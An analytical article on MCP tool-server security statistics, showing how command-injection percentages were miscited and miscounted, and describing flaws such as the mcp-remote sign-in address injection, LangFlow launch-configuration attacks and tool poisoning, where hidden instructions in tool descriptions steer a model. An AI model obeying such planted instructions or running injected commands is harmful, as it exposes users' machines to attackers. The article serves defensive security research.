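News reports then changed the claim further. InfoQ's *A Security Nightmare* (2025) says that command injection affects "over 43% of MCP tools" and attributes the finding to Docker. A server can offer dozens of tools, so a share of tools is a third quantity, which neither Docker nor Equixly had claimed to measure. heise online's *MCP security nightmare* (2025) took the figure from Docker's section on OAuth and reported that 43 percent of the analysed servers were affected by malicious OAuth processes, a different problem from command injection.

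Akamai's *How to Prevent Command Injection and SQL Injection Attacks over MCP* is one of the more careful accounts. It names Equixly, mentions the one-month period and gives all four percentages, but it changes "some of the most popular" servers to "the most popular".

Equixly itself has used the number loosely. Its sales datasheet, *MCP Security Testing* (2026), states that "43% of MCPs" contain command injection vulnerabilities and no longer mentions that the figure comes from a sample. Sutton and Gorgiev's *Equixly MCP Integration* (June 2026) refers only to "a significant share of MCP servers tested", which is vaguer but much easier to defend.

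*MCP Security Statistics 2026* (Kumar, 2026) also makes the survey look newer than it is. It attributes the 43% to an Equixly "offensive-security assessment" dated 2025 to February 2026, which makes a month of testing look like a year of it. There probably was no such assessment. Equixly's *Offensive security for MCP servers* (2026) appeared that February, but it repeats the old percentages and cites the 2025 post as their source.

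Kumar's list contains a second 43%, this one based on a count. Of 30 CVEs that researchers filed for tool servers within 60 days in early 2026, 13 involved command injection. *MCP Security 2026* (2026) gives the same percentage in a breakdown of "30+" CVEs by type of attack, which also adds up to 100. This 43% is clearly a share of flaws, not of servers. The match with Equixly's number is probably a coincidence, but readers could mistake the two for measurements of the same thing.

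*I Scanned 50 Open-Source MCP Servers. Here Is What I Found* also gives the figure. The article advertises a $29 security scanner, and its author, Atlas Whoff, describes itself as an AI agent that runs a software business. The article reports a "command injection risk" in 43% of the 50 servers, which would be 21.5 servers. The percentages for missing input validation, path traversal and hardcoded secrets don't correspond to whole numbers of servers either. Only the 18% for server-side request forgery does, at nine servers. The other four percentages therefore can't be counts from a scan of 50 servers.

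## What larger studies counted

Later studies examined far more servers than Equixly did, and most published their counts. Their rates still range from 0.18% to more than 40%. Some of that spread comes from which servers they examined, but more comes from what each study counted as a hit.

Ananto and colleagues kept the servers the same and changed the tool. They ran their own system, ToFu, and five other analysers on 273 servers:

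| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The language model reviews a tool and judges it unsafe | 119 (44%) |
| ToFu | A tool accepts hostile input, and a reviewer reproduces the problem | 118 (43%) |
| CodeQL | Code matches a general security rule | 95 (35%) |
| ToolFuzz | A tool fails or gives wrong answers when an agent uses it | 92 (34%) |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | Input can flow to a dangerous call | 48 (18%) |
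| Cisco MCP Scanner | A description looks suspicious or doesn't match the code | 46 (17%) |
| VIPER-MCP, agent | An agent completes an attack | 11 (4%) |

Of the servers, 198 (73%) were flagged by at least one of the five other analysers. A survey of these servers could therefore have reported anything from 4% to 73% without an arithmetic error. Two tools can also flag similar numbers of servers without flagging the same ones. ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number, but only 71 servers were on both lists. Two random lists of that length would share about 51.

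### From a dangerous call to a working attack

The weakest evidence that a server is vulnerable is a dangerous call somewhere in its code. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) searched servers for functions that run system commands, such as Python's `subprocess.run`. A search like that would match both the broken and the repaired `find_file`, because both use such a function to run `ls`.

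Scanners look for patterns that often accompany a flaw. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. The same scan found tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, in 5.5%. Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025), which advertises the company's scanner, reports command injection in 28% of servers.

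A dangerous call in the code is stronger evidence of a vulnerability if a caller's input can reach it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, ran a pattern scanner and then checked whether each match was inside a tool's code. But input that reaches a listed call can still be harmless. For example, Sun and colleagues list `execFile()` as a dangerous call, although it doesn't start a shell by default.

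A person who reads the code can rule out such cases, as Oliveira and Fiser did for a sample. TrendAI analyzed 9,695 servers and confirmed exploitable flaws in 2,259 of them, according to ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Thousands of MCP Servers* (2026).

The best evidence comes from running the attack and observing its effect. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in an isolated environment for a sample of their system's reports. Ananto and colleagues sent hostile values directly to the tools, while Sun and colleagues had an agent send them.

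The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, with percentages worked out from the counts where a study gives none.

| Study and date | Population | Method | What counts as a hit | Result | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, September 2025 | 8,060 servers from six marketplaces | Search for listed functions | A call that runs system commands | About 1,410 (17.5%) | Unknown, since a call is not a flaw |
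| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,899 open-source servers | Code scanners | A general vulnerability reported by a scanner | 7.2% | Not separated |
| Enkrypt AI, October 2025 | About 1,000 leading servers | The company's own scanner | A critical flaw reported by the scanner | 32% | 28% |
| *Same Name, Different Server*, August 2026 | 14,353 servers in a public registry | Pattern search, corrected for false alarms | A command-injection pattern | 1.06%, or 0.18% after correction | All of it |
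| Li and Gao, mid-2025 | 31,058 servers in four registries | Scanner, then a check that the match is in a tool | A dangerous pattern inside a tool | 833 (2.7%); reviewers confirmed 37 of 41 sampled | Not separated |
| Oliveira and Fiser, 2025 data | About 19,000 repositories | AI agents flag flaws and people check a sample | A flaw that a reviewer judges exploitable | 93 of 2,287 sampled candidates, or about 610 flaws in all | About 140 flaws, in at most 0.7% of repositories |
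| TrendAI, July 2026 | 9,695 servers | Not explained in ThreatCluster's summary | A confirmed exploitable flaw | 2,259 (23.3%) | Not separated |
| Zha and colleagues, November 2026 | 10,121 servers | AI-assisted code analysis and tests of a sample | An effect that a person reproduces | 124 of 150 sampled reports | Not separated |
| Ananto and colleagues, 2026 | 273 servers with a working tool | Hostile arguments sent to each tool | A bug that a reviewer reproduces | 118 (43.2%) | 3 bugs, in at most 1.1% of servers |
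| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 39,884 repositories | Code analysis, then attacks through an agent | An attack with a visible effect | 106 flaws (0.27 per hundred) | About half |

Researchers who checked their hits and counted command injection separately found it in roughly 1% of servers or fewer. Enkrypt AI reported a far higher figure, 28%, but published no check of it. TrendAI's 23% is harder to dismiss because it counts confirmed flaws, though of several kinds.

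Other published percentages measure different things. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that a preliminary audit flagged nearly 8% as potentially malicious, which is a judgement about the developer's intentions. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* reports that Backslash Security found around half of more than 15,000 servers to be dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built, but carelessness is too vague to count. Practical DevSecOps' *MCP Security Statistics 2026 Report* (2026) lists figures like these one after another, including one that 82% of 2,614 implementations use file operations "prone to path traversal". That figure seems to count dangerous calls, but the report lists it beside figures for servers that testers called vulnerable.

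### Where the denominators went

Guo and colleagues report how many servers contain command-execution calls but don't give a percentage. The count is 17.5% of the 8,060 servers they analyzed. They started with 16,950 server listings and discarded more than half as placeholders, inactive copies of other projects or otherwise of little value. Dividing the same count by all the original listings would give about 8%.

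The introduction to their paper states that 11.2% of servers contain code that may call sensitive functions of any kind. That can't be right if 17.5% contain command-execution calls alone. Their detailed results put the number with any sensitive call at 4,095, or 51%.

Ananto and colleagues also looked for command-execution calls, and found them in 31% of Python repositories and 33% of JavaScript ones. They chose repositories with at least ten stars and used their own list of functions. Even the simplest count can therefore differ almost twofold between studies.

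Li and Gao's code analysis covered four of six registries and extracted tools from 31,058 servers. It flagged 833 of these servers as vulnerable, a rate of 2.7%. The rate ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so, where the analysis flagged 377 of 8,484 servers. Their abstract suggests a lower overall rate of 1.2% because it mentions the 833 alongside all 67,057 servers in the six registries. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing servers, also uses the larger total, describing their work as pattern matching on 67,057 entries.

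One sentence in the paper describes those totals as tools rather than servers, but this is probably a slip. Li and Gao calculate the 4.4% as a share of servers, and they explain the totals by duplicate links, deleted repositories and servers without tools, all of which would reduce a count of servers. Zha and colleagues found about nine tools per server, so if the 8,484 were tools, there would be roughly 950 servers, and the 377 flagged servers would be about 40% of them.

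Guo and colleagues found that about a third of projects appear in more than one marketplace, so some of the 833 servers may be duplicates.

Li and Gao then read the code of 41 of the 377 flagged servers on mcp.so and confirmed the flaw in 37. With a sample that small, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be between 78% and 96%, which would put the rate on mcp.so between 3.4% and 4.3%. They confirmed a flaw if a tool's argument reached a dangerous call unchecked. A `run_command` tool would meet that test even when working as described. Their published example is a charting server that passes its input to `eval`, which isn't command injection either, because `eval` runs text as Python code.

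Zha and colleagues report 27,123 findings in 10,121 servers. They warn that their counts describe what their system reports, not how common confirmed flaws are. They do not give the number of servers with at least one real flaw, and the total number of findings can't supply it, because ten findings could come from ten servers or from one.

Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 of the 150 reports they sampled. At that rate, the full set would contain about 22,400 real findings, or more than two per server. Oliveira and Fiser confirmed only 4% of their sampled candidates, but the two groups evidently used different tests. Zha and colleagues checked whether the predicted effect occurred, such as a new file or a new process. Oliveira and Fiser also checked whether the effect gave an attacker anything that the server didn't already allow.

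Zha and colleagues' main example falls between a flaw and a tool that works as described. A server offers `write_file` and `execute_command`, which rejects dangerous commands such as `rm`. An attacker can write a script containing the forbidden command and then ask `execute_command` to run the script. This seems to be a flaw, since the server's author tried to forbid the command, but a survey of one tool at a time would probably miss it. Such combinations make up 31% of the system's reports, and reviewers confirmed 19 of the 20 they tested. In all 19, the final tool produced the effect only with the earlier step.

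### Trend Micro's estimate, step by step

Oliveira and Fiser's estimate for Trend Micro is the most useful of these to work through, because they published every step:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws flagged by an AI agent in about 19,000 repositories | 17,558 |
| Candidates left after the same model reviewed its own results | Just over 15,000 |
| Candidates chosen at random for closer checks | 2,287 |
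| Candidates kept by an agent built on a different model | 438 |
| Flaws confirmed by people | 93 |

The 93 confirmed flaws are 21.2% of the 438 that people reviewed and 4.1% of the 2,287 in the sample. Oliveira and Fiser multiply 4.1% by 19,000 to get about 770.

The units don't match. The 4.1% is a rate per *candidate*, and 19,000 is a number of *repositories*. The sample came from the 15,000 or so candidates, so that is the number to multiply:

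```
93 / 2,287 × 19,000 ≈ 770    (their estimate)
93 / 2,287 × 15,000 ≈ 610    (flaws among the candidates)
```

The error is small only because the agent happened to produce nearly as many candidates as there were repositories. If it had produced 100,000 candidates with the same accuracy, the correct estimate would be about 4,100 flaws, but the paper's method would still give 770.

The estimate of 610 is a number of flaws, although the study's summary presents it as a number of repositories. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The true number of repositories with these flaws is probably lower, because the sample included only about one candidate in seven and would often have picked up a single flaw from a repository that had several.

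Oliveira and Fiser give a range of 600 to 1,650, mostly because nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the last agent discarded. They assume that this agent kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. With the corrected multiplier, the range becomes roughly 470 to 1,300. Neither range includes flaws that the original agent never flagged.

Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 21 (22.5%) allowed remote code execution. Scaled up, that is about 140 across all the repositories. Even if all of these were command injections and each were in a different repository, they would affect only 0.7% of the repositories.

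That figure may be too low for a different reason. The reviewers set aside 56.4% of the 438 cases as irrelevant in context. They dismissed some flaws in stdio servers because anyone with direct access to such a server would already be a bigger problem. But an attacker may be able to reach a stdio server through the user's agent. About 42 of the dismissed cases involved remote code execution, and Oliveira and Fiser accept that some may be exploitable. Counting all of them would raise the estimate to about 410 flaws, in at most 2.2% of repositories. That is probably too high, since some of the dismissed cases only let a caller do what the server already permitted.

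A later TrendAI analysis reported confirmed flaws in 23% of servers, ten times the corrected 2.3% from Oliveira and Fiser, who also work for TrendAI. ThreatCluster's summary of the analysis gives a total of 4,982 separate issues but doesn't explain what TrendAI counted as confirmation. If 22.5% of those issues allowed remote code execution, as in the earlier study, between 5% and 12% of the servers would be affected. Applying the earlier percentage is only a guess, but the result is a good reason not to treat 1% as settled.

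### A hundred working exploits

VIPER-MCP, by Sun and colleagues, required the most proof. It counted a flaw only if an agent called the right tool, the hostile value reached the dangerous call, and the attack had a visible effect. It found 106 new flaws in 39,884 repositories, or 0.27 per hundred repositories. The flaws were command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery.

About half of the 106 flaws were probably command injections. The paper lists 66 flaws with CVE numbers, and 34 of them are command injections, almost the same proportion as in Shi and colleagues' collection of disclosed flaws. If that proportion holds for all 106, about 55 were command injections, or 0.14 per hundred repositories. One of the 34 is in a program called command-executor-mcp-server, even though Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to run commands. The program may allow only certain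 commands, but its name shows how hard the exclusion is to apply.

The rate is only a minimum for how common these flaws are. It leaves out flaws that were already public and servers in languages other than Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. VIPER-MCP also has to start a server before it can attack it, and many servers need an account or a database that a test machine doesn't have. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the 39,884 they managed to start, so readers can't calculate the rate among servers that VIPER-MCP could attack.

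The rerun by Ananto and colleagues suggests that the undercount is large. Four of the agent's 11 successful attacks were on tools meant to run code. Excluding those leaves seven of the 273 servers, or 2.6%, which is about ten times the rate in the large scan. However, all 273 servers had at least ten stars and at least one tool that worked on the test machine, so they were easier to attack than the average repository.

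In the test on 130 servers with known flaws, VIPER-MCP missed ten, and Sun and colleagues report a miss rate of 7.7%. But VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaws in 67 of those servers, so the ten misses were among the other 63, whose flaws came from public records. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that the system doesn't look for, and the flaws it had found in the 67 servers were all of types it does look for.

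```
10 / 130 = 7.7%     (as published)
10 /  63 = 15.9%    (other people's finds only)
```

Detecting 84% of the flaws that other people had found is still a good result. But dividing 106 by 0.84 would not give a sound estimate of the true total, because the researchers had already got all 63 servers in the 84% test running at the flawed version. In the large scan, there was no guarantee that every server would run.

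### Scanners that flag clean servers

The same test included 130 servers that two experts had checked and found free of such flaws. It also included two existing scanners: MCPSafetyScanner, which uses several AI agents to probe a running server, and Cisco's MCP Scanner, which mainly examines tool descriptions and settings.

| Scanner | Flawed servers flagged | Clean servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
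| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 (36.2%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 (92.3%) | 0 of 130 |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged clean servers more often than flawed ones. Suppose somebody used it for a survey in which 2% of the servers really had a flaw:

```
0.02 × 36.2% + 0.98 × 43.1% ≈ 43%
```

The survey would report that 43% of servers were vulnerable. If every server had a flaw, it would report 36%. Cisco's scanner would report between 25% and 27% however many servers were actually vulnerable. Scanning 10,000 servers would make these results more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

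There's no sign that Equixly used either scanner, so the match with its number is a coincidence. The comparison is also somewhat unfair. Sun and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system and changed MCPSafetyScanner's prompt to make it give a yes-or-no answer. The experts had cleared the 130 servers only of flaws in which hostile input reaches a dangerous call, so a scanner might have flagged one of them for a real weakness of another kind. VIPER-MCP's perfect score is partly due to its design, because it reports a flaw only after an attack works.

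Still, a survey based on a scanner needs some test of this kind, and vendors rarely publish one. Enkrypt AI advertises 98% accuracy on critical vulnerabilities and no false positives among its critical findings, but it doesn't describe how it measured either. Its main example is a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs groups of containers. The server passes a free-text command to a shell, and Enkrypt AI counts 13 critical command injections in it. Oliveira and Fiser list what appears to be the same server among those with confirmed exploitable flaws, so this example is probably sound, but one example can't validate a rate of 28%.

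### The other 43 percent

ToFu found verified bugs in 118 of 273 servers, and 118 divided by 273 is 43%. Anyone looking for support for Equixly's figure could easily cite this one. But Equixly's 43% was for command injection, and ToFu's covers bugs of every kind:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
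| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

In reflected output, a tool returns hostile text without making it safe for display, which can be dangerous if a web page shows the result. In log injection, a caller adds misleading text to a program's log, such as a fake entry. These two types account for 68% of the bugs, and neither runs a command on the server. The three command injections affect at most three servers, or 1.1%. A rate of 43% would mean about 117 affected servers.

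ToFu could have missed some command injections. It tested most tools for only a minute, and an AI model chose which checks to apply to each tool. But the choice of checks doesn't seem to explain the low number. When Ananto and colleagues ran every check on every tool, they found 13 more real bugs, none of them command injections.

The results also show that a dangerous call is weak evidence that a server is vulnerable to command injection. If command-execution calls are as common among the 273 servers as in the larger set of repositories, almost 90 of the servers contain one, but ToFu confirmed a command injection in at most three.

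Even the 43% for all bugs depends on which servers are counted. The researchers began with 13,875 records and discarded most of them for having too few stars, being in the wrong language or failing to install. ToFu ran a tool on 417 servers, and at least one call succeeded on 273 of them. The 43% is a share of those 273, and dividing by 417 instead would give 28%. Both denominators are reasonable, but neither percentage applies to tool servers in general.

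### Whether ten servers bring the risk to 92 percent

*MCP Poses Security Risks* describes how Golan Yosef of the security company Pynt analyzed more than 280 popular servers. Yosef called a server high-risk if it both accepted input from unsafe sources, such as web pages or emails, and offered powerful actions, such as running code. 9% of the servers met both conditions. According to the analysis, the chance of a vulnerable setup rises to 36% when a user connects two servers and 92% with ten. Yosef did not disclose the formula used to calculate these chances.

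If each server independently has a probability *p* of being high-risk, the chance that at least one of *n* servers is high-risk is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If *p* is 9%, the formula gives 61% for ten servers, not 92%. But the formula may be too simple, because two servers can be dangerous together even if neither is high-risk alone. One might fetch a hostile web page and the other might run a command contained in that page. Yosef demonstrated an attack of this type.

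The published shares allow for that as well. Of the servers, 13% accepted unsafe input, 72% offered a sensitive capability and 9% did both, so 24% did neither. A setup is exposed if it includes at least one server that accepts unsafe input and at least one with a sensitive capability, which may be the same server. For *n* independent servers, the chance is:

```
1 − 0.87^n − 0.28^n + 0.24^n
```

The two subtracted terms are the chance that no server accepts unsafe input and the chance that none has a sensitive capability. The last term adds back the cases counted in both.

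| Servers connected | Published | At least one high-risk server | Danger may be split between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Both formulas give results below the published figures. Those figures would roughly fit the simple formula if 20% to 22% of servers were high-risk, but the published figure for one server is 9%. Yosef may have used a model in which servers make each other more dangerous in some further way, but nobody can check this without the formula.

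The general point still holds, because either formula gives an agent connected to many servers a better than even chance of an exposed setup. Enkrypt AI repeats the 92% as the probability of "a successful exploit", but in addition to an exposed setup, an exploit requires an attacker, a model that follows the hostile text and a user who doesn't stop it.

The figure isn't about command injection either. If 1% of servers had such a flaw, the chance that ten independently chosen servers would include at least one flawed server would be about 10%. If 43% did, the chance would be more than 99%, so the uncertainty about single servers matters even more for people who connect many. In practice, the choices aren't independent. A company that installs ten servers from one careful supplier probably runs less risk than this calculation suggests, and one that installs ten hobby projects runs more.

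### What to ask about a percentage

A reader who meets a new figure can learn most of what matters from a few questions:

- **What is it a percentage of?** Servers, tools, flaws and scanner reports all give different numbers. If the figure is an estimate for a larger group, the rate and the number it multiplies need the same unit.
- **Would the repaired `find_file` count as a hit?** If it would, the study is counting dangerous calls. If `run_command` would count too, some of the hits are tools that work as described.
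- **Which servers dropped out?** A study that runs attacks can say nothing about servers that wouldn't start, and a study of popular servers may not apply to the rest.
- **Who checked the hits, and how did they choose them?** A random sample of 50 is worth more than a dozen striking examples. The researchers should also have tried the scanner on servers known to be clean.
- **How many of the hits are command injections?** A total for all vulnerabilities can be forty times as large, as it was for ToFu.

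## Who can reach a flaw from outside the machine

A count of flawed servers doesn't show how many of the flaws an outsider could use. On Maria's laptop, the original `find_file` takes requests only from the client that started it, so an outsider has to go through her agent. If Maria's company puts the same handler on a web address with no login, anyone who finds the address can send `report.txt; id` and read the reply.

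### How severity scores treat access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard system, scores flaws from 0 to 10 based on the damage they can do and how easily an attacker can reach them. Three flaws in LangFlow, an open-source program for building agents, show how access alone affects the score. IBM, which handles LangFlow's vulnerability reports, rated all three as open to attack over a network and gave them the highest ratings for damage. Their ratings differ only in the account the attacker needs. The first score below is from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026), and the others are from IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*.

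| Flaw | Account the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12940 | None | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-17623 | An ordinary account | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-17625 | A highly privileged account | 7.2 |

If the attacker in the second row also had to be on the machine already, the formula would give 7.8.

These are base scores, which describe the software rather than a particular installation. IBM notes that the customer's environment also affects the overall score. Until version 1.13, for example, LangFlow's default settings logged every visitor in as a superuser without a password, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). With that setting, the flaw rated 7.2 was probably as open to strangers as the one rated 9.8.

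A base score can also overstate the risk. A flaw in a tool server that supports both stdio and HTTP gets one base score, so someone who runs the server only over stdio may see "critical" for a flaw that no network caller can reach.

### Strangers on the internet

*Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla, is the best attempt to test servers that strangers can reach. Padilla gathered up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run from eleven sources, including package registries, public records of web certificates and internet-wide scanners. A program sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept those that answered correctly. Four runs in July 2026 found 640 different servers.

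Padilla then ran a testing program on 414 of them. The others rejected its requests, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. After checking the stronger findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a flaw reported in an advisory.

The paper doesn't give the number of command injections among the 68. It reports "command injection" hits on 38 servers, but that category also covers SQL injection, in which input changes a database query. The one published case from the command-injection test was an SQL injection.

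Some of the 38 may not be flaws. The test counts any reply that contains the hostile string as evidence of injection. If the repaired `find_file` receives `report.txt; id`, `ls` returns a "file not found" error that contains the whole string. A human reviewer would notice this, but the paper describes its counts by category as estimates.

Excluding weak authentication, the categories total 275 hits, and Padilla filed 68 advisories, or about one for every four hits. At that rate, about nine of the 38 would be real flaws, affecting roughly 2% of the tested servers, and some of those flaws would be SQL injections. This rough estimate assumes that hits of every type were equally likely to be real flaws, which nobody has checked.

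#### What "no OAuth" leaves out

According to the paper, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth authentication. Those servers aren't necessarily open to everyone, because a server can require an API key or a fixed token instead. In the third run, the only one with a count, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use their tools with no credential.

The paper's ethics section states that Padilla tested only servers that required no authentication, but the paper also reports that 34 of the 414 had OAuth. Perhaps those servers let anyone connect and required credentials only when a caller tried to use a tool.

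*Exposed by Design* also counts 687 tools that offer shell execution without authentication. Padilla identified them by names and descriptions such as `run_command` and `exec`. Most of these tools work as described, so they have no injection flaw to fix, but anyone who can call one can run shell commands without an injection.

The number of servers is more informative than the number of tools. The paper describes its critical servers as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and its last three runs found 17, 41 and 35 of them. That is at most 93 different servers, with an average of more than seven shell tools each. Few servers need seven ways to run a command, so the search may have picked up tools that execute something else, such as a database query. Other tools may run commands in a disposable container that the owner intends the public to use.

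In the third run, 41 of the 464 servers (about 9%) were critical. Three days later, 42% of all the servers from that run had disappeared, but only 22% of the critical ones had. The servers with an open shell were evidently not just short-lived experiments.

All of this applies only to servers that answer over HTTP. The company Censys scanned for these servers in May 2026 and found more than 21,000 addresses, so Padilla's 640 are about 3% of a population that changes daily.

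### Neighbours and web pages

A server on a laptop can also be open to a network without its owner realising. An HTTP server listening on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from the same computer, but one listening on `0.0.0.0` accepts them from every network the computer has joined, unless a firewall blocks them.

The security company Backslash examined the code of thousands of public tool servers meant for local use. Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) report in *Hundreds of MCP Servers Vulnerable to Abuse* that hundreds of them listened on `0.0.0.0`, so someone on the same network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could send requests to them. Dozens of servers allowed arbitrary commands, and "several" had both problems.

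Only that last group matters here, and among thousands of servers, "several" would be a fraction of one per cent. Backslash's example code takes a parameter named `command` and runs it, so the dozens may include tools designed to run commands. If a server is on `0.0.0.0`, though, it makes little difference to the person in the café whether it runs commands by design or because of a flaw.

Listening on `127.0.0.1` blocks connections from other computers, but not necessarily requests from websites that a developer visits. A script on a web page runs in the visitor's browser, which can send requests to programs on the same computer. MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own debugging tool, was vulnerable in this way (CVE-2025-49596). It consists of a web page and a local proxy that starts tool servers on request. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't authenticate requests, so a hostile page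 could send it a launch command. The fix made the proxy require a secret token.

Endor Labs describes the same kind of attack on OpenCode, an AI coding agent whose local server accepted requests without a login. A script on a website could open a session and have the server run a shell command. The attack worked in Firefox. Chrome 142 and later may ask the user before letting a page contact the local network.

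MCPJam, another inspection tool, combined both mistakes. It listened on all networks and ran commands sent by anyone, without a login. 0xdf (2026), in *HTB*, demonstrates the flaw, CVE-2026-23744, on a machine that the company Hack The Box built for people to practice breaking into. The fastest player to reach a user's account took six minutes and 21 seconds, and a different player had full control of the machine after eight minutes and 20 seconds. Players know there is a flaw to find, so real attackers would probably be slower, but the attack doesn't need much skill.

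All three inspection and coding tools did what their developers wanted when the developers made the request. Passing arguments as a list would not have helped, because the caller supplied the whole command.

### A sign-in address that runs a command

Two flaws in client software removed a protection that comes with using a remote tool server. Such a server runs on somebody else's computer, so connecting to it should be much safer than installing a program.

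The first was in mcp-remote, a small program for hosts that can only start local servers. The host starts mcp-remote over stdio, and mcp-remote passes the messages on to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a hostile server could use this connection to run commands on the user's computer:

1. The server refuses the first request and asks the user to sign in.
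2. mcp-remote asks the server for the web address of its sign-in page.
3. The server sends an address with a command hidden in it.
4. mcp-remote passes the address to `open`, a package that opens web pages in the browser.
5. On Windows, `open` puts the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows shell, which runs the hidden command.

PowerShell, much like a Unix shell, runs the contents of `$(...)` first. The handler in `find_file` and the package `open` therefore had the same flaw, but with `open` the hostile text came from the server and the damage was to the client.

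On macOS and Linux, `open` started the browser without a shell. JFrog could still make it launch some existing programs there, but with little control over their arguments. The package received the same hostile address in each case, but an attacker got full control of the command only where a shell interpreted the address.

The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Even if the server was trustworthy, someone on the same local network as the user could intercept a plain HTTP connection and replace the address. JFrog calls this the first full remote code execution against a client "in a real-world scenario", meaning a realistic setup. JFrog ran the attack itself and reports no victims.

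#### The same package, fifteen months later

In October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed nearly the same flaw in OpenCode, again in the sign-in step on Windows and in an old version of `open`. Somebody had reported the package's behaviour as a command-injection risk in 2023, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). Version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode had stayed on an earlier one.

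Between the two disclosures, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) reported that hostile servers could take over the computers of people using Claude Code and Gemini CLI, because many clients didn't validate what a server sent during sign-in. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traces the problem to desktop and command-line clients having to open a browser to finish signing in. Standard functions for this, such as Python's `webbrowser`, are generally safe, but developers may choose a third-party package that isn't.

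Checking that the address begins with `http` or `https` would not have protected OpenCode, because an attacker can hide the command inside an ordinary HTTPS address (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). OpenCode added the check, but the update to `open` fixed the flaw.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released the fix on 28 September without requesting a CVE or publishing an advisory. Without a CVE, vulnerability scanners won't warn people who still use the old version. Anomaly considers servers that a user configures to be "outside our trust boundary". The protocol's maintainers argue similarly that a local server can already run code because the user has started it. The argument is much weaker for a remote server, because Maria lets it answer her agent's requests but doesn't let it run programs on her laptop.

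Pillar's proposed score of 9.8 seems too high, however. A flaw normally gets that score only if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and this one works only after the developer adds the server and starts to sign in. Accounting for that condition and changing nothing else would lower the score to 8.8.

### LangFlow from April to October

Among the products that OX Security's argument about launch configurations covers, LangFlow has the best evidence of real attacks. In April 2026, OX Security named it as one of the products with critical vulnerabilities. The first family of attacks OX describes covers products whose settings accept a launch command from a visitor who hasn't logged in. But LangFlow isn't in OX's table of CVEs.

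IBM's own records from the summer describe flaws close to OX's route. The closest is CVE-2026-12940, which Lutra Security's entry dates to 30 July and which affects the part of LangFlow that starts stdio servers. Besides a command, a launch configuration can set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. Some of them can make the bash shell run extra commands. LangFlow's list of forbidden variables omitted three dangerous ones, which an attacker could use without an account.

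A day later, IBM published seven more flaws in LangFlow's protocol features. One was an unchecked command field in server configurations, the same mistake OX had described, but exploiting this one required an account. Another let a user write new entries into the launch configurations of code editors on the same computer. IBM credits outside researchers for two of the flaws, neither of them from OX, and names nobody for the other five, so it's unclear whether OX's report led to any of these fixes.

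Other flaws did not require a launch configuration. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* describes a missing permission check that let unauthenticated users call other users' tools with superuser rights.

#### The October bulletin

On 28 October, IBM announced two flaws with severity scores of 9.8 that affected every LangFlow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains how an attacker could combine them. The attacker first requests a superuser session from the automatic login, something an earlier fix had failed to prevent. The attacker then uses LangFlow's protocol address to list the available tools, build a workflow containing Python code with them, and have LangFlow run it.

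LangFlow lets its users run Python by design, much as a tool named `run_command` lets them run commands, so no text has to escape from an argument in this attack. By default, though, LangFlow treated every visitor as its most trusted user. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* had already described how the same default made a different code flaw exploitable without an account.

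Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default. IBM offers no workaround for people who can't upgrade. The Hacker News notes that the bulletin doesn't make clear whether servers with automatic login already off were vulnerable.

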